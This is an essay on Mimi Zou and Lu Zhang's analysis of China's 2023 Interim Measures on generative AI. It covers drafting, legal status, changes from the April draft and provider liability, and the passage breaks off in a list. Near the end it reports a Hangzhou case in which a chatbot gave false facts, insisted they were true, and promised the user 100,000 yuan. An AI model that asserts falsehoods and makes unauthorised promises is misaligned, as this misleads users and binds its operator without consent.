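# Mimi Zou's analysis of China's 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI services

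## Mimi Zou's article and the rules it examines

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (the Interim Measures) are the Chinese government's rules for anyone who offers generative AI to the public. Generative AI means models that produce text, images, audio, video and similar content, including the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Seven agencies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published the rules on 13 July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. The 24 articles require providers, the organisations or people offering the service, to keep prohibited content out of the model's output, train on data from lawful sources, protect users' personal information and label some kinds of output. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without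 offering it to the mainland public. AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, provides the full text in English as *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

Article 3 commits the state to equal emphasis on development and security, meaning growing the AI industry and containing its risks. The legal scholar Mimi Zou asks how far one set of rules can do both, given that so many of its duties fall on providers and concern the control of information. According to her CV at Tenth Floor Chambers, the Sydney barristers' chambers where she has practised since 2026, Zou held the first post in Chinese law at Oxford and then a chair in commercial law at Exeter. From 2024 to 2026 she headed the School of Private and Commercial Law at the University of New South Wales (UNSW). Her earlier books are on Chinese contract law, which may be why she gives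 so much attention to liability in rules that mainly control content.

Mimi Zou wrote the analysis with Lu Zhang, who teaches at the journalism and communication school of the China University of Political Science and Law in Beijing. *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* (Zou and Zhang, 2025) appeared in the journal Cambridge Forum on AI: Law and Governance on 6 January 2025. Their chapter *Navigating China's Regulatory Approach to Generative AI* (Zhang and Zou, 2025), which went online on 8 August 2025, covers the same subject in the Cambridge Handbook of Generative AI and the Law, which Zou co-edited. The journal accepted the article on 11 October 2024, so the newest Chinese texts in it are drafts from September of that year, and enough time has passed to check some of its forecasts.

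### From draft to rule in three months

The CAC released a draft for public comment on 11 April 2023 (the April draft), 132 days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT (Brussee, 2026, *Public Consultation and Policy Change in China’s Cyber Governance*). The draft had 21 articles. The public had until 10 May to respond, according to *China invites public opinion on generative AI draft regulation* (Cao, 2023), published the day the draft came out. The final text came out 64 days after that deadline, much changed and considerably milder.

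Zou and Zhang estimate that the whole process, including the first drafting, took under three months. This is slightly low, because 93 days passed between the publication of the draft and that of the final rules, and the CAC must have started writing before April. The process was still remarkably fast, and they contrast it with the several years a statute can take to pass through the National People's Congress, China's legislature.

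A Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) executive meeting approved the Interim Measures on 23 May, only thirteen days after comments closed, according to the order that brought the rules into force, which precedes the official text in the CAC's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023). The heads of the seven agencies signed on 10 July. The order does not give the dates on which the other six agencies agreed, so it is unclear from the order whether the CAC rewrote its draft in under two weeks or whether much of the rewriting followed the May meeting, while the other agencies had the text.

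The CAC issued the April draft alone. The final text also needed the agreement of six other bodies: the National Development and Reform Commission, which does China's economic planning; the ministries of education, science and technology, industry and information technology, and public security; and the broadcasting regulator. Several of these exist to promote industry and research and do not ordinarily police speech. The Legislation Law, which sets out who in China may make which rules, probably explains why so many bodies signed. Under Article 92 in China Daily's English version, *Legislation Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2023), when a matter falls to more than one department, either the State Council, China's cabinet, issues a regulation or the departments issue a rule jointly.

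### A departmental rule with no end date

Zou and Zhang call the Interim Measures "administrative regulations". That is reasonable in ordinary English, but the phrase has a specific meaning in Chinese law. Statutes passed by the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee rank highest below the constitution. Administrative regulations, which the State Council makes and the premier signs, come next. Ministries and similar agencies make departmental rules, which their heads sign and which rank below both. The Interim Measures belong to this lowest tier, and SESEC, a European standards project in China, describes them as the country's first departmental rules on generative AI.

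The Interim Measures are binding despite their low rank. NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023), a guide to that year's amendments to the Legislation Law, lists the bodies that may issue binding rules of this kind: the ministries and other cabinet-level departments, agencies directly under the State Council with regulatory powers, and, since March 2023, other bodies named in a national law. The low rank does limit what the rules may contain. Under Article 91 of the Legislation Law, a department may not reduce anyone's rights or add to anyone's obligations without a basis in a statute or a State Council regulation, decision or order. This partly explains why the Interim Measures rely so heavily on other texts. Article 1 names four statutes as their basis, on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. Under Article 21, the authorities punish violations according to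 those same statutes. Only if the statutes don't cover a violation may the authorities issue warnings, public criticism or orders to correct and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

Zou and Zhang read the word "interim" as a sign that the rules are probably temporary, because Chinese regulators often try an approach out in a provisional instrument before committing to it in a higher one. This is a plausible account of intent, but Article 24 gives the rules a start date and no end date. The Legislation Law sets a two-year limit on certain stopgap rules of local governments, but its articles on departmental rules contain nothing similar. The agencies can therefore keep the Interim Measures interim for as long as they like. Morrison Foerster, a law firm that keeps a list of Chinese AI rules, still includes them, alongside newer measures for AI services that simulate human personalities and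 emotions.

### One technology at a time

That list also illustrates what Zou and Zhang, following other commentators, call a vertical approach to regulation, in which regulators write separate rules for each technology or use as the need arises. Their example of the alternative, a horizontal approach, is the European Union's AI Act, a single law for nearly all uses of AI. They see speed as the advantage of the vertical approach. An agency dealing with only one kind of service can issue or amend a binding text in months.

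The distinction between horizontal and vertical regulation is not a clean one. As Zou and Zhang point out, generative AI disrupted the risk categories in the original proposal for the AI Act. European lawmakers had to add a tier for general-purpose models, with heavier duties for those that pose a "systemic risk", so the horizontal law now has a vertical part. China's rules, in turn, cover a technology with far broader uses than a news feed, and they affect search, education, entertainment and office work.

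The Interim Measures built on two earlier sets of Chinese rules. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) is the best guide to both, and Zou and Zhang draw on it repeatedly. The CAC and three other agencies issued the first set, on recommendation algorithms, on 31 December 2021. Sheehan traces it to 2017, when the Communist Party turned against ByteDance's news apps because their algorithms decided what each user saw, which threatened the party's control of the public agenda. The rules require platforms to promote "mainstream value orientations" and manually intervene in their lists of trending topics. Other provisions, added as the rules were developed, give users a right to switch recommendations off, delivery workers some protection from the software that schedules them, and customers some protection from price discrimination. The rules also created a registry in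 which companies file details of their algorithms.

The second instrument, dated 25 November 2022, deals with "deep synthesis", the use of algorithms to generate or alter text, images, audio and video. Officials introduced it because they were worried about deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated recordings of people. Providers must keep such content within the state's information controls, label it where it might mislead the public, and have their users register under their real names. Sheehan notes that the timing was poor, because ChatGPT appeared five days later.

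On paper, the deep synthesis rules already covered most of what ChatGPT does. Zou and Zhang call the Interim Measures the first legally binding instrument in the world aimed specifically at generative AI. This is correct, but only because of the word "specifically", since a binding Chinese text had applied to machine-generated writing and pictures for months. *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation*, published in The China Project, presents all three instruments as answers to a regulatory vacuum, which seems too strong for 2023. According to Sheehan, the regulators wanted a new text so soon because CAC officials found rules designed around deepfakes a poor fit for chatbots. He observes that the April draft covered nearly the same ground, with more attention to text and training data. Zou and Zhang report that no official has explained how the two sets of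 rules relate, and that at least one Chinese scholar thought the existing ones sufficient. They think that large language models, the systems behind the new chatbots, had raised the risk from false or illegal content well beyond what the drafters had in mind in 2022.

### State-led, with outsiders in the room

Zou and Zhang describe Chinese AI policy as led by the state. This fits the State Council's 2017 development plan, which called for ethical norms and rules in some areas by 2020, a first set of AI laws and regulations by 2025, and a fuller system by 2030. But they warn against seeing the policy as purely top-down. Technology companies, engineers, academics, journalists and policy researchers also help shape the rules, in what Zou and Zhang call a negotiable policy space.

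Sheehan's research includes two examples of outsiders influencing the rules. The company Tencent popularised the term "deep synthesis" as a harmless-sounding replacement for "deepfakes", and regulators adopted it. Reporting and scholarship on the dangerous working conditions of food couriers led to the clauses on scheduling in the 2021 rules. In both cases, outsiders influenced the vocabulary or the added provisions but did not change the central aim of controlling information.

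Zou and Zhang's evidence that the Interim Measures were made openly is the comment period and the changes that followed it. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the CAC was following routine when it asked for comments. Brussee points out that the State Council has required public comment on virtually all major new regulations since 2018. The consultation is also one-way. People may write to the CAC by email or post, or, for legislative documents, use a Ministry of Justice website, and there is usually one round. The CAC's meetings with invited companies and experts are separate and closed to the public. Brussee compared drafts and final versions of CAC documents and concludes that bureaucratic complexity and the state's own policy preferences influence what changes after a consultation more than pressure from society does.

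Zou and Zhang also take from Sheehan the idea that this way of governing is iterative, in that regulators issue a rule, watch what happens, and then update, replace or repeal it. Sheehan thinks regulators learn from this process and build reusable tools. The algorithm registry of 2021, for example, reappears in both later instruments. Zou and Zhang agree that the Interim Measures introduce few new regulatory tools. They cite a commentator who finds only two real novelties, the duties on training data and the treatment of the provider as a "content producer" directly responsible for what it publishes.

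This approach has produced a patchwork of overlapping texts. Article 12 of the Interim Measures requires a company with a public chatbot to label images and video under the deep synthesis rules. If the service could sway or mobilise the public, Article 17 also requires the company to make a filing under the 2021 rules. Three groups of agencies issued these three instruments, and under the Legislation Law all departmental rules have the same authority. Where two of them conflict, the State Council decides which applies. Zou and Zhang would like a general AI law, then on the State Council's legislative agenda, to sort out these overlaps.

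Zou summarised the argument for CIBEL, UNSW's centre for Chinese business and economic law, while the handbook was in preparation. She said the Interim Measures focus mainly on content safety and security and place a range of obligations on providers, while a key aim of the policy is to help China's generative AI industry grow. She recommended "a more nuanced regulatory approach" that would clarify who is liable for what, spread liability more evenly, and give providers "safe harbours", meaning exemptions for those who have taken specified precautions. Zou and Zhang think it reasonable to hold a provider responsible for what its model generates, and mainly object that the rules place so few obligations on anyone else.

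## What changed between the April 2023 draft and the July text

Zou and Zhang report three changes to the April draft. The final text covers only services offered to the public, drops a duty to fine-tune a model (train it further) within three months of finding unlawful output, and places lighter obligations on providers overall. All three claims are broadly right, but each needs a qualification, and they omit several of the biggest changes.

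The differences below come from comparing Huang, Toner and colleagues' (2023) translation of the draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, with AGORA's English copy of the final text.

| Subject | April draft | Interim Measures | Do Zou and Zhang report the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | No stated exemption (Art. 2) | Express exemption for bodies that do not serve the mainland public (Art. 2) | Yes |
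| Unlawful output | Filter it and prevent a repeat within three months, for example by retraining (Art. 15) | Stop and remove it, correct the model, report to the authorities; no fixed deadline (Art. 14) | Yes, the deadline |
| Training data | Be able to ensure truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity (Art. 7) | Take effective measures to improve these qualities (Art. 7) | No |
| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate (Art. 4) | Take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability (Art. 4) | No |
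| Security assessment and algorithm filing | All services for the public, before launch (Art. 6) | Only services able to sway or mobilise the public (Art. 17) | No |
| User identity | Users must give real identity information (Art. 9) | No clause | No |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in some cases (Art. 20) | No fine of its own (Art. 21) | No |
| Support for innovation | One article on basic technology (Art. 3) | Clauses in Arts 3, 5, 6 and 16 | In general terms |

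The Chinese originals from the Cyberspace Administration of China bear out the translations on all these points except the scope of the draft.

### Scope, deadline and number of duties

In Huang and colleagues' translation, the draft applied to the research, development and use of generative AI products, and also to services for the public. This matches Zou and Zhang's account that the draft reached beyond public services. Sun and Zeng (2023), in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, call a widely circulated translation with the same wording misleading. They read the draft as applying only when the public was served. The Chinese grammar favours their reading, since a single clause joins developing or using the technology to serving the mainland public. If they are right, the July text made explicit a limit that the draft had left unclear.

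The July text also helped companies by partly clarifying whom the rules cover. Sun and Zeng had asked whether a model licensed to one firm for in-house use counted as a service to "the public", a term the draft did not define. Article 2 of the final text exempts the firm as long as it does not itself offer the service to the mainland public. (Zou and Zhang mistakenly place the exemption in Article 3.) The supplier's position is less certain, because the final text does not define "the public" either. Abiri and Huang (2023), in *A Red Flag?*, a note in the digest of the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology (JOLT), point out that elsewhere in Chinese law the term covers companies as well as individuals. In their view, even a foreign service aimed only at businesses or researchers falls under the rules unless its users are fixed in advance.

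The July text kept the duty to retrain but dropped the draft's three-month deadline. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must correct the problem through further training or similar measures, and must now also report it to the authorities. The draft's duty was broader, covering any output that fell short of its requirements. Angela Huyue Zhang, in *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 working paper, thinks dropping the deadline lifted a potentially immense burden, given what it costs to train a large model. That seems right for a company that would have missed the deadline, but providers also lost a fixed period in which they could make corrections.

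The July text probably made providers' duties lighter, but whether it made them fewer depends on how one counts them. It omits the draft's ban on profiling users from what they type. Providers no longer have to cut off users who merely breach business ethics or social morality, and they now have to guard only minors against overreliance on the service. The draft treated information about training data and algorithms as something that could affect users' trust, whereas providers now give it to inspectors on request. But the final text also requires providers to sign service agreements with registered users, publish their complaint procedures and response times, and use only lawfully sourced foundation models, the general models on which other companies build services.

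### Softer standards for data and output

The training data clause shows the CAC's retreat most clearly. Under the draft, providers had to be able to ensure that their data was true, accurate, objective and diverse. Developers train models on vast amounts of open internet text, sometimes with synthetic data added, and Sun and Zeng report that industry representatives and lawyers doubted whether anyone could guarantee the authenticity of such data. Under Article 7 of the final text, providers must instead take effective measures to improve the data. Zou and Zhang quote the new wording without mentioning the old, so their article does not show how far the CAC moved.

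The draft also required all generated content to be true and accurate. Read literally, this would have put every chatbot in breach, because language models sometimes "hallucinate", or produce fluent statements with no basis in fact. Article 4 of the July text instead requires effective measures, suited to the type of service, to improve transparency, accuracy and reliability.

How much easier this is for providers depends on the word "effective". Angela Zhang sees a shift from strict liability, where a bad result is enough, towards negligence, where a provider is at fault only if it took too little care. Abiri and Huang argue that Chinese law often judges effectiveness by results. They cite the noise pollution law, which requires anyone emitting noise to take effective measures to reduce it, and note that the Interim Measures contain no exemption for a provider that took sufficient care.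 Even on their view, the result Article 4 requires is better accuracy, which a provider can show without a perfect record. They accept this later in their note, where they describe the new benchmarks as relative. Angela Zhang's description does not fit prohibited content, which the final text bans without reference to effort.

The draft required every provider to submit a security assessment to the CAC and file its algorithm before serving the public. Sun and Zeng report that seven Chinese scholars proposed requiring the assessment only for services that could actually sway or mobilise the public. Article 17 applies that limit to both procedures. Abiri and Huang suggest that a tool used only for planning trips might be exempt from both. Zou and Zhang explain Article 17 but do not mention that the draft applied these requirements to every provider.

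Abiri and Huang call the removal of identity checks a clear win for technology companies and privacy advocates. This may overstate the gain, because the draft clause merely applied the Cybersecurity Law, which the CAC could not change by revising its own rules. The 2022 deep synthesis rules also separately require real-name registration. Zou and Zhang mistakenly list user identification among the duties in Chapter III of the final text. The chapter has no such requirement, and its closest provision limits keeping data that reveals who a user is.

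The draft's fines would have applied only where no statute covered the violation and the provider refused to correct it or the case was serious. The sums were trivial for a large technology company. A more valuable concession may be that, in such cases, the authorities can no longer order a provider to close its service permanently under these rules alone, though they can order a suspension.

### What the revision kept or tightened

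Both the April draft and the July text hold providers responsible for output as its producers, and require them to label images and video and to use lawful sources of training data. Both also count companies as providers if they offer a model through a programming interface, which lets other software use it. Content must still conform to "socialist core values", the party's official list of public virtues.

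Some controls became stricter. The July text also bans content that endangers national security and interests, harms the country's image or undermines social stability. But the agencies removed a vague ban on anything that might disrupt the economic or social order, and the ban on false information now refers to "fake and harmful" information. Article 4 applies to users as well as providers. A provider that finds a user breaking the law may now warn or restrict the user instead of cutting them off, but it must keep records and report the case to the authorities.

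The new Article 20 requires the CAC to ask other bodies to take technical measures against foreign services that break Chinese rules. The draft already applied to any service the mainland public could reach, as Sun and Zeng pointed out, so Article 20 changes enforcement more than scope. Article 23, also new, requires foreign investors to comply with foreign investment laws.

### The case that development gained ground

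Zou and Zhang infer from the revision that development gained weight relative to security. They note that official statements about the Interim Measures consistently name development first, and they cite Articles 1 and 3. Article 1 is poor evidence of a change because the draft's first article already opened with the healthy development of generative AI and mentioned no security aim. The revision added national security, the public interest and the rights of citizens and organisations. Article 3 is better evidence because its pairing of development and security is new, although it gives the two equal emphasis.

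Word order is a weak guide in any case. In its published answers to questions about the rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China quotes Xi Jinping telling a meeting of the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, to value the development of general AI, foster innovation and guard against risk, which again puts development first. Yet Abiri and Huang cite a Politburo meeting, apparently the same one, as a sign of new caution, because Xi had not mentioned preventing risk at a session on AI in 2018.

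The final text cites the law on scientific and technological progress as a legal basis, which the draft did not, and this is firmer evidence. Zou and Zhang think the citation ties the rules to China's pursuit of technological leadership and self-sufficiency. Angela Zhang adds that the Ministry of Science and Technology oversees the law, and sees the citation as a sign of the ministry's role in regulating AI. However, the citation gives companies no new rights, and Article 21 also lists the law among those under which the authorities may punish providers.

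Zou and Zhang also point out that the final text separates the technology from the services built on it. The draft had no chapters, but the final text covers technology in Chapter II and services in Chapter III. They read this as a sign that regulators did not want to interfere too much with the development of core models. Articles 5 and 6 fit this reading because they encourage new applications across industries, shared computing power, public platforms for training data, and independent innovation in chips.

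The rest of the chapter fits less well. Articles 7 and 8 impose binding duties on how providers handle training data and have people annotate it. Zou and Zhang also say the chapter encourages "trial and error", but that phrase does not appear in the Cyberspace Administration of China's text. And they acknowledge critics' objection that the definition of a provider is broad enough to include the developers of foundation models. The separation therefore protects a laboratory until it offers its model to the public, and much less after that.

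The exemption for research and internal use is the best example listed in Zou's analysis, because it frees whole activities from the rules, even if the April draft was also meant to exclude them. But the strongest support for Zou's inference comes from changes the analysis does not discuss. Under the July text, a provider only has to improve its data and may not need a security assessment, so it is plainly better off than under the April wording.

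Two legal scholars also treated falling behind technologically as a security risk. Zou and Zhang cite Wang Liming, a civil law scholar who helped draft China's Civil Code, for the view that it is the most significant danger China faces from generative AI. According to Abiri and Huang, Wang thinks strict liability would hinder the technology, so the law should reduce or waive a provider's liability where technical limits make a flaw unavoidable, as the rules on medical liability do. He would also distinguish cases where a user maliciously induced the output. Angela Zhang cites the other scholar, Zhang Linghan, who wrote the day after the rules came out that failure to develop was the greatest insecurity.

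If regulators think this way, a concession to industry can be a security measure, and describing the revision as a victory of one goal over the other is misleading. The argument shows that slowing the industry harms security, but not how that harm compares with the harm a particular rule prevents. A ban on user profiling, for instance, might have harmed security very little. Zou and Zhang present the argument as a view among prominent scholars and don't show that the drafters shared it.

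### A signal to investors or a deliberate brake

Angela Zhang goes further than Zou and Zhang, applying the legal scholar Richard McAdams's theory that law influences people partly by conveying information and helping them coordinate, not just by threatening punishment. Investors in 2023 had reason to doubt the government's intentions. Its 2020–2022 crackdown on technology companies had wiped more than $1 trillion off their market value, and the economy was weak. She argues that a law is a more credible signal than a policy statement because several agencies have to agree on it. Investors could infer from the softened text that officials who favoured AI development had gained the upper hand, and agencies and courts could infer that they should enforce it leniently. She thinks the rules do little to protect the public because they largely repeat existing law and leave hard questions open,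 such as when training on someone else's work infringes copyright.

Her reading explains most of the softening. It also accounts for Articles 5 and 6, which place no obligation on any company and make more sense as policy statements. The loss of the profiling ban fits her view that the public gained little, although users did get clearer complaint procedures. The new reporting duties and the longer list of banned political content fit her reading much less well. She infers hard bargaining between the CAC and other agencies largely from the outcome, and she concedes that the signal is weaker because the rules are interim.

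Abiri and Huang conclude almost the opposite, that the Chinese government chose to slow generative AI down, mainly for internal political reasons. They argue that providers will be extremely careful because the rules impose liability for outcomes, place preventive duties on the companies supplying the technology, and cover foreign services. They also suggest that covering foreign services may protect domestic companies by discouraging foreign competitors. They know that the draft was stricter, and they interpret the narrower security assessment as a sign that regulators were concentrating on political risk. Their interpretation accounts well for the provisions that Angela Zhang's leaves unexplained.

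Abiri and Huang's claim that the government intended to slow the industry does not account for the exemption of research, or for the promise of public training data and shared computing power. A government that wanted to slow the technology would be unlikely to exempt the laboratories developing it. One of the preventive duties they list, protecting users from overreliance, applies only to minors in the final text. They also infer the intention too quickly from the cost of compliance, which could just as well be a side effect. Their evidence better supports the narrower claim that the government was willing to accept a slower rollout of public chatbots in return for control over what they produce. That would explain why the agencies relaxed the requirements on accuracy and data quality but added to the list of banned political content.

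## Why the provider answers for what the model writes

Article 9 makes a company that offers a chatbot to the public responsible for the chatbot's answers as their producer. Zou and Zhang write that no earlier Chinese regulation had given an AI provider this responsibility. Chinese law had generally distinguished between those who make content and those who carry it, and most of the argument over Article 9 is about which of the two a chatbot provider resembles.

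### Producers, platforms and users before 2023

Zou and Zhang describe the older division, in which content producers are directly liable when their content infringes someone's rights. A platform that only helped, for example by hosting a user's post, is liable only if it knew or should have known about the infringement. The Tsinghua law professor Cheng Xiao explains in *On Generative Artificial Intelligence's Tort Liability for Infringement of Right to Reputation* (2026) how Articles 1195 to 1197 of the Civil Code apply this to platforms. A platform that knows or should know of an infringement and fails to act in time shares liability with the user. A platform that had no reason to know is liable only if it fails to act promptly after the victim notifies it, and only for the harm its delay added.

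In Cheng's view, an AI provider whose model defames someone is directly liable, but only if it was at fault, meaning it acted intentionally or negligently. As a producer, it cannot use the defence that nobody had told it about the content.

The main administrative rules on online content make a similar division. These are the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on the Ecological Governance of Network Information Contents* (2019), in force since March 2020. Producers may not make or publish illegal content, which ranges from subversion to slander. They must also take measures against "adverse" material, a looser category that includes gossip, misleading headlines and vulgarity. Platforms must inspect the content on their services. When they find either kind of material, they must deal with it immediately, keep records and report it. Users also may not post illegal content.

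Under Article 34 of the 2020 rules, the platform disciplines a producer of illegal content by issuing warnings, restricting functions or closing the account. This assumes that the platform and the producer are different parties. If a chatbot provider is treated as the producer, it can hardly discipline itself, so that task is left to the authorities.

Zou and Zhang also discuss "principal obligations" (*zhuti zeren*), a term regulators use for a platform's overall responsibility for content. It began as a political term for the responsibilities of party organisations and government departments, and entered legislation in 2014 through an amendment to the Workplace Safety Law. Nobody has properly defined it for online content. Zou and Zhang cite one scholar who reads it as making the platform ultimately responsible for any unlawful activity on its service, and others who consider it a form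 of strict liability. Both readings are hard to reconcile with the Civil Code, under which a platform is not liable for a user's infringement if it neither knew nor should have known about it. The term makes more sense as a description of what regulators expect of a platform than as a rule about compensation.

### One unlawful answer

Article 9 makes providers responsible as producers "in accordance with law", in AGORA's translation, so most of the detail of that responsibility has to come from other texts, including the 2020 rules. Zou and Zhang divide the duties in the Interim Measures into producer duties and service provider duties. The producer duties are the ban on prohibited content and the duties on training data, annotation and labelling. The service provider duties are to protect minors from overreliance, keep the service stable, deal with illegal content and handle complaints.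 This division is their own and not entirely consistent, since they list the complaints procedure under service duties in a table but under producer duties in the text.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a local restaurant owner, and it falsely replies that the owner was convicted of poisoning customers. Article 4 forbids infringing anyone's reputation, and the 2020 rules forbid producers from making slanderous content. Read literally, these rules put the provider in breach as soon as the answer appears, before any employee has seen it.

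The provider's other duties begin when it discovers the answer, perhaps because the owner has used the complaints channel required by Article 15. Under Article 14, the provider must promptly stop the model from generating the claim, stop transmitting it, and remove it where possible. It must then correct the fault through further training or similar measures and report the matter to the authorities.

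Deleting a defamatory post usually removes that copy for good, but a model can produce the same claim again for the next person who asks. For this reason Xu Wei (2024), in *On the Application of Notification Rule in the Scenario of Generative AI Infringement*, argues that the measures required after a complaint should aim to prevent a recurrence. Xu would accept a conversation record or a screenshot as sufficient notice. Xu would also put a time limit on the duty to prevent recurrence and make its extent depend on the business model and the state of the technology, whereas Article 14 contains no such limits.

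The provider need not act against a user who asked an innocent question. If the user was deliberately producing smears to post online, the provider must warn them, restrict their functions, or suspend or terminate their service, and must also keep the records and report the user. Zou and Zhang attribute this duty to Article 10, but it is in the second paragraph of Article 14. Article 10 requires providers to state their service's intended users and uses, guide users towards lawful use and protect minors from overreliance.

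### The objection to the double burden

Zou and Zhang report two objections to this combination of duties. Yao and Li (2023), in *Legal Regulations on the Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence Content*, consider it too onerous and harmful to the industry's development. Xu Wei objected in 2023 that the earlier rules had kept the duties of content producers separate from those of technical services. According to Cheng, Xu also argued that AI providers have less control over output than ordinary content providers, and that classing them as content providers would unnecessarily disturb existing law.

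In 2023, regulators began to treat the machine's output as the provider's own. This was a real break with earlier rules, but it is easy to exaggerate. The 2020 rules define a producer and a platform by what each does, and the definitions allow one company to be both, as a news site that publishes its own articles and hosts readers' comments would seem to be. The 2022 deep synthesis rules already required AI services to review users' inputs and the results, so providers had extensive duties to police content before Article 9.

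Zou and Zhang argue that generative AI combines producing content, providing a service and using it in a way that the old categories did not anticipate. The user's prompt matters, but the provider's pre-training and fine-tuning also directly affect the output. The provider therefore takes part in the writing, unlike a company that hosts other people's posts.

Cheng makes the same argument in more detail. Developers choose the data and have people label it, and careless or prejudiced labels carry over into the model. They also choose the algorithms and training objectives, which determine the probabilities the model uses to compose each answer. They do not intervene in individual answers, but they set the conditions for all of them. Cheng concludes that the output is the provider's own act and that the notice and knowledge rules do not excuse the provider. Yao, one of the critics of the double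 burden, argued similarly in 2025 that an AI search service whose model writes the answer cannot claim to be a mere technical intermediary.

This seems right as far as authorship goes. A false claim about the restaurant owner may not exist anywhere until the model composes it, so if the provider is only a carrier, there may be no one whose content it carries. Cheng also argues that providers must be the authors because the law obliges them to prevent harmful output. This argument is weaker, because platforms have long had similar obligations without being treated as having written their users' posts.

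The argument from training is also better evidence that developers influence a model's output than that they control it. A developer can make false accusations rarer but cannot predict which ones will remain. Cheng allows for this by treating the user's conduct and the limits of the technology as factors in deciding who was at fault. The administrative rules have no equivalent stage, which gives Yao and Li's objection some force. The burden in practice depends on how regulators treat a provider that took reasonable care but whose model still produced something illegal.

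### Companies that build on someone else's model

Zou and Zhang's reply fits a company that trains its own model, but it fits much less well when a company only puts its own interface on a model it rents from another firm. Zou and Zhang seem aware of this, because they refer to the involvement of "certain" service providers. Article 9 makes no such distinction. Cheng notes that a provider may be the developer or a separate operator, but then uses the developer's control over the model to argue that providers in general are responsible.

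In *Challenges and Responses of Generative Artificial Intelligence to the Governance of Online Information Content*, a report from Renmin University's law school, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a chain of four firms. One develops a model, another supplies training data, a third offers the model through a programming interface, and a fourth builds the application where a user types the prompt. The firm that trained the model can change how it behaves but may not be able to see who uses the application, while the application company can see its users but usually can't retrain the model. Yang and colleagues would give firms with their own models a higher duty of care over training, limit the duty of firms that fine-tune an existing model mainly to the fine-tuning, and expect firms that deal directly with the public to supervise users more closely.

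Article 14 refers to "measures such as" further training, so an application company might comply by filtering the output or asking its supplier for a correction instead. But it isn't clear from the text that either would be enough.

Zou and Zhang propose giving foundation model developers room to experiment and subjecting the application companies downstream to closer scrutiny, with reasonable safe harbours. This is hard to reconcile with their own defence of Article 9. If training is what makes a provider a producer, the foundation model developer is most clearly the producer, yet their proposal would give it lighter duties. One could defend the proposal on other grounds, since the downstream company chooses the purpose and the audience and is better placed to add warnings, but that would make responsibility depend more on deployment than on training. Yang and colleagues suggest dividing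 the duties according to what each firm can do, which avoids this problem.

### Users, appeals and safe harbours

Zou and Zhang argue that the rules place too little responsibility on parties other than providers, mostly users. Article 4 also binds users but attaches no direct liability to them, and nearly all the detailed duties in the Interim Measures fall on providers. (Zou and Zhang place those duties in Chapter IV, but they are mostly in Chapter III.) They fear that providers will bear disproportionate responsibility for content that users largely direct. They suggest grading each user's responsibility by how much the user contributed and what the user intended to do with the result.

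Their criticism is accurate for the Interim Measures, but users can be liable under other laws. Cheng describes a case in which a user fed another person's WeChat profile photo into an AI tool, produced bare-breasted cartoon images and posted one in a photography group they both belonged to. The Beijing Internet Court treated the software as a tool and held the user liable for damaging the person's reputation. This was an easy case because the user had chosen to make and publish the image and continued after being asked to stop. Zou and Zhang's proposal would matter more where an ambiguous prompt and a flaw in the model both contributed to the harm.

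They also point out that the Measures give a wrongly suspended user no stated right of appeal. Article 15 helps a little by requiring providers to answer complaints within published time limits, and Article 18 lets users complain to the authorities if a service breaks the rules. The required service agreement may also give the user a contractual claim. But no provision sets a standard for reviewing a suspension or requires anyone other than the provider to review it. Providers have an incentive to suspend users too readily, because they may be penalized for leaving an offender active but probably not for suspending an innocent user.

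Zou and Zhang recommend safe harbours, which would limit providers' liability without ending their status as content producers. Their model is the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which protects internet services from liability for users' copyright infringements if they meet certain conditions, such as removing material promptly after a valid notice. The analogy is imperfect because that law concerns material supplied by somebody else. A safe harbour for chatbots would have to specify both what the provider must do in advance, such as testing, filtering and warning users, and how it must respond when something goes wrong. In *The Assumption and Limitation of Indirect Infringement Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Provider* (2024), Yang Xianbin also accepts that providers are both producers and platform managers, and proposes exemptions that vary by type of case.

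### A hallucination in court

The last gap Zou and Zhang identify is in civil law. The Interim Measures concern a provider's duties to the state, which regulators enforce with administrative penalties. They don't cover when an injured person can claim compensation, how to calculate it, or who has to prove what. The Civil Code supplies general principles, but Zou and Zhang note that Chinese law has no specific rules on damages or the burden of proof for harm caused by AI. They would like legislators to add such rules, possibly in a general AI law.

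A case in the Hangzhou Internet Court has since shown how far the general principles can go. The fullest English account is CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, who worked from the court's summary because the judgment was not public. In 2025 a man asked a chatbot about university admissions. It gave him details of a campus that did not exist, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*. When he objected, it insisted that the details were correct. It then told him that he would receive 100,000 yuan if they were wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan, arguing that the information had misled him and that the promise was binding.

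The court dismissed the claim in December 2025, and neither side appealed. (Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG dates the dismissal to January 2026, but the court had announced on 29 December that the judgment was final.) The court held that an AI system has no legal personality and cannot itself make a promise. It also found that the chatbot was not acting as the company's agent and that the company had not programmed it to offer compensation. The man could not reasonably have relied on the offer, the court held, because such systems are so unpredictable.

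For the false information, the court applied the ordinary fault rule in Article 1165 of the Civil Code rather than strict product liability, because it classified the chatbot as a service under Article 2 of the Interim Measures. The man therefore had to show both fault and harm. The court reasoned that generative AI lacks the stable, inspectable quality standards of a product, and that strict liability would burden providers and hold back innovation.

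To decide whether the company was at fault, the court divided its duty of care into three parts:

- **Prohibited content.** Providers have stricter duties to review toxic, harmful and illegal material. For merely inaccurate answers, the court read Article 4's requirement of effective measures as a duty to make an effort, with no guarantee of a correct result.
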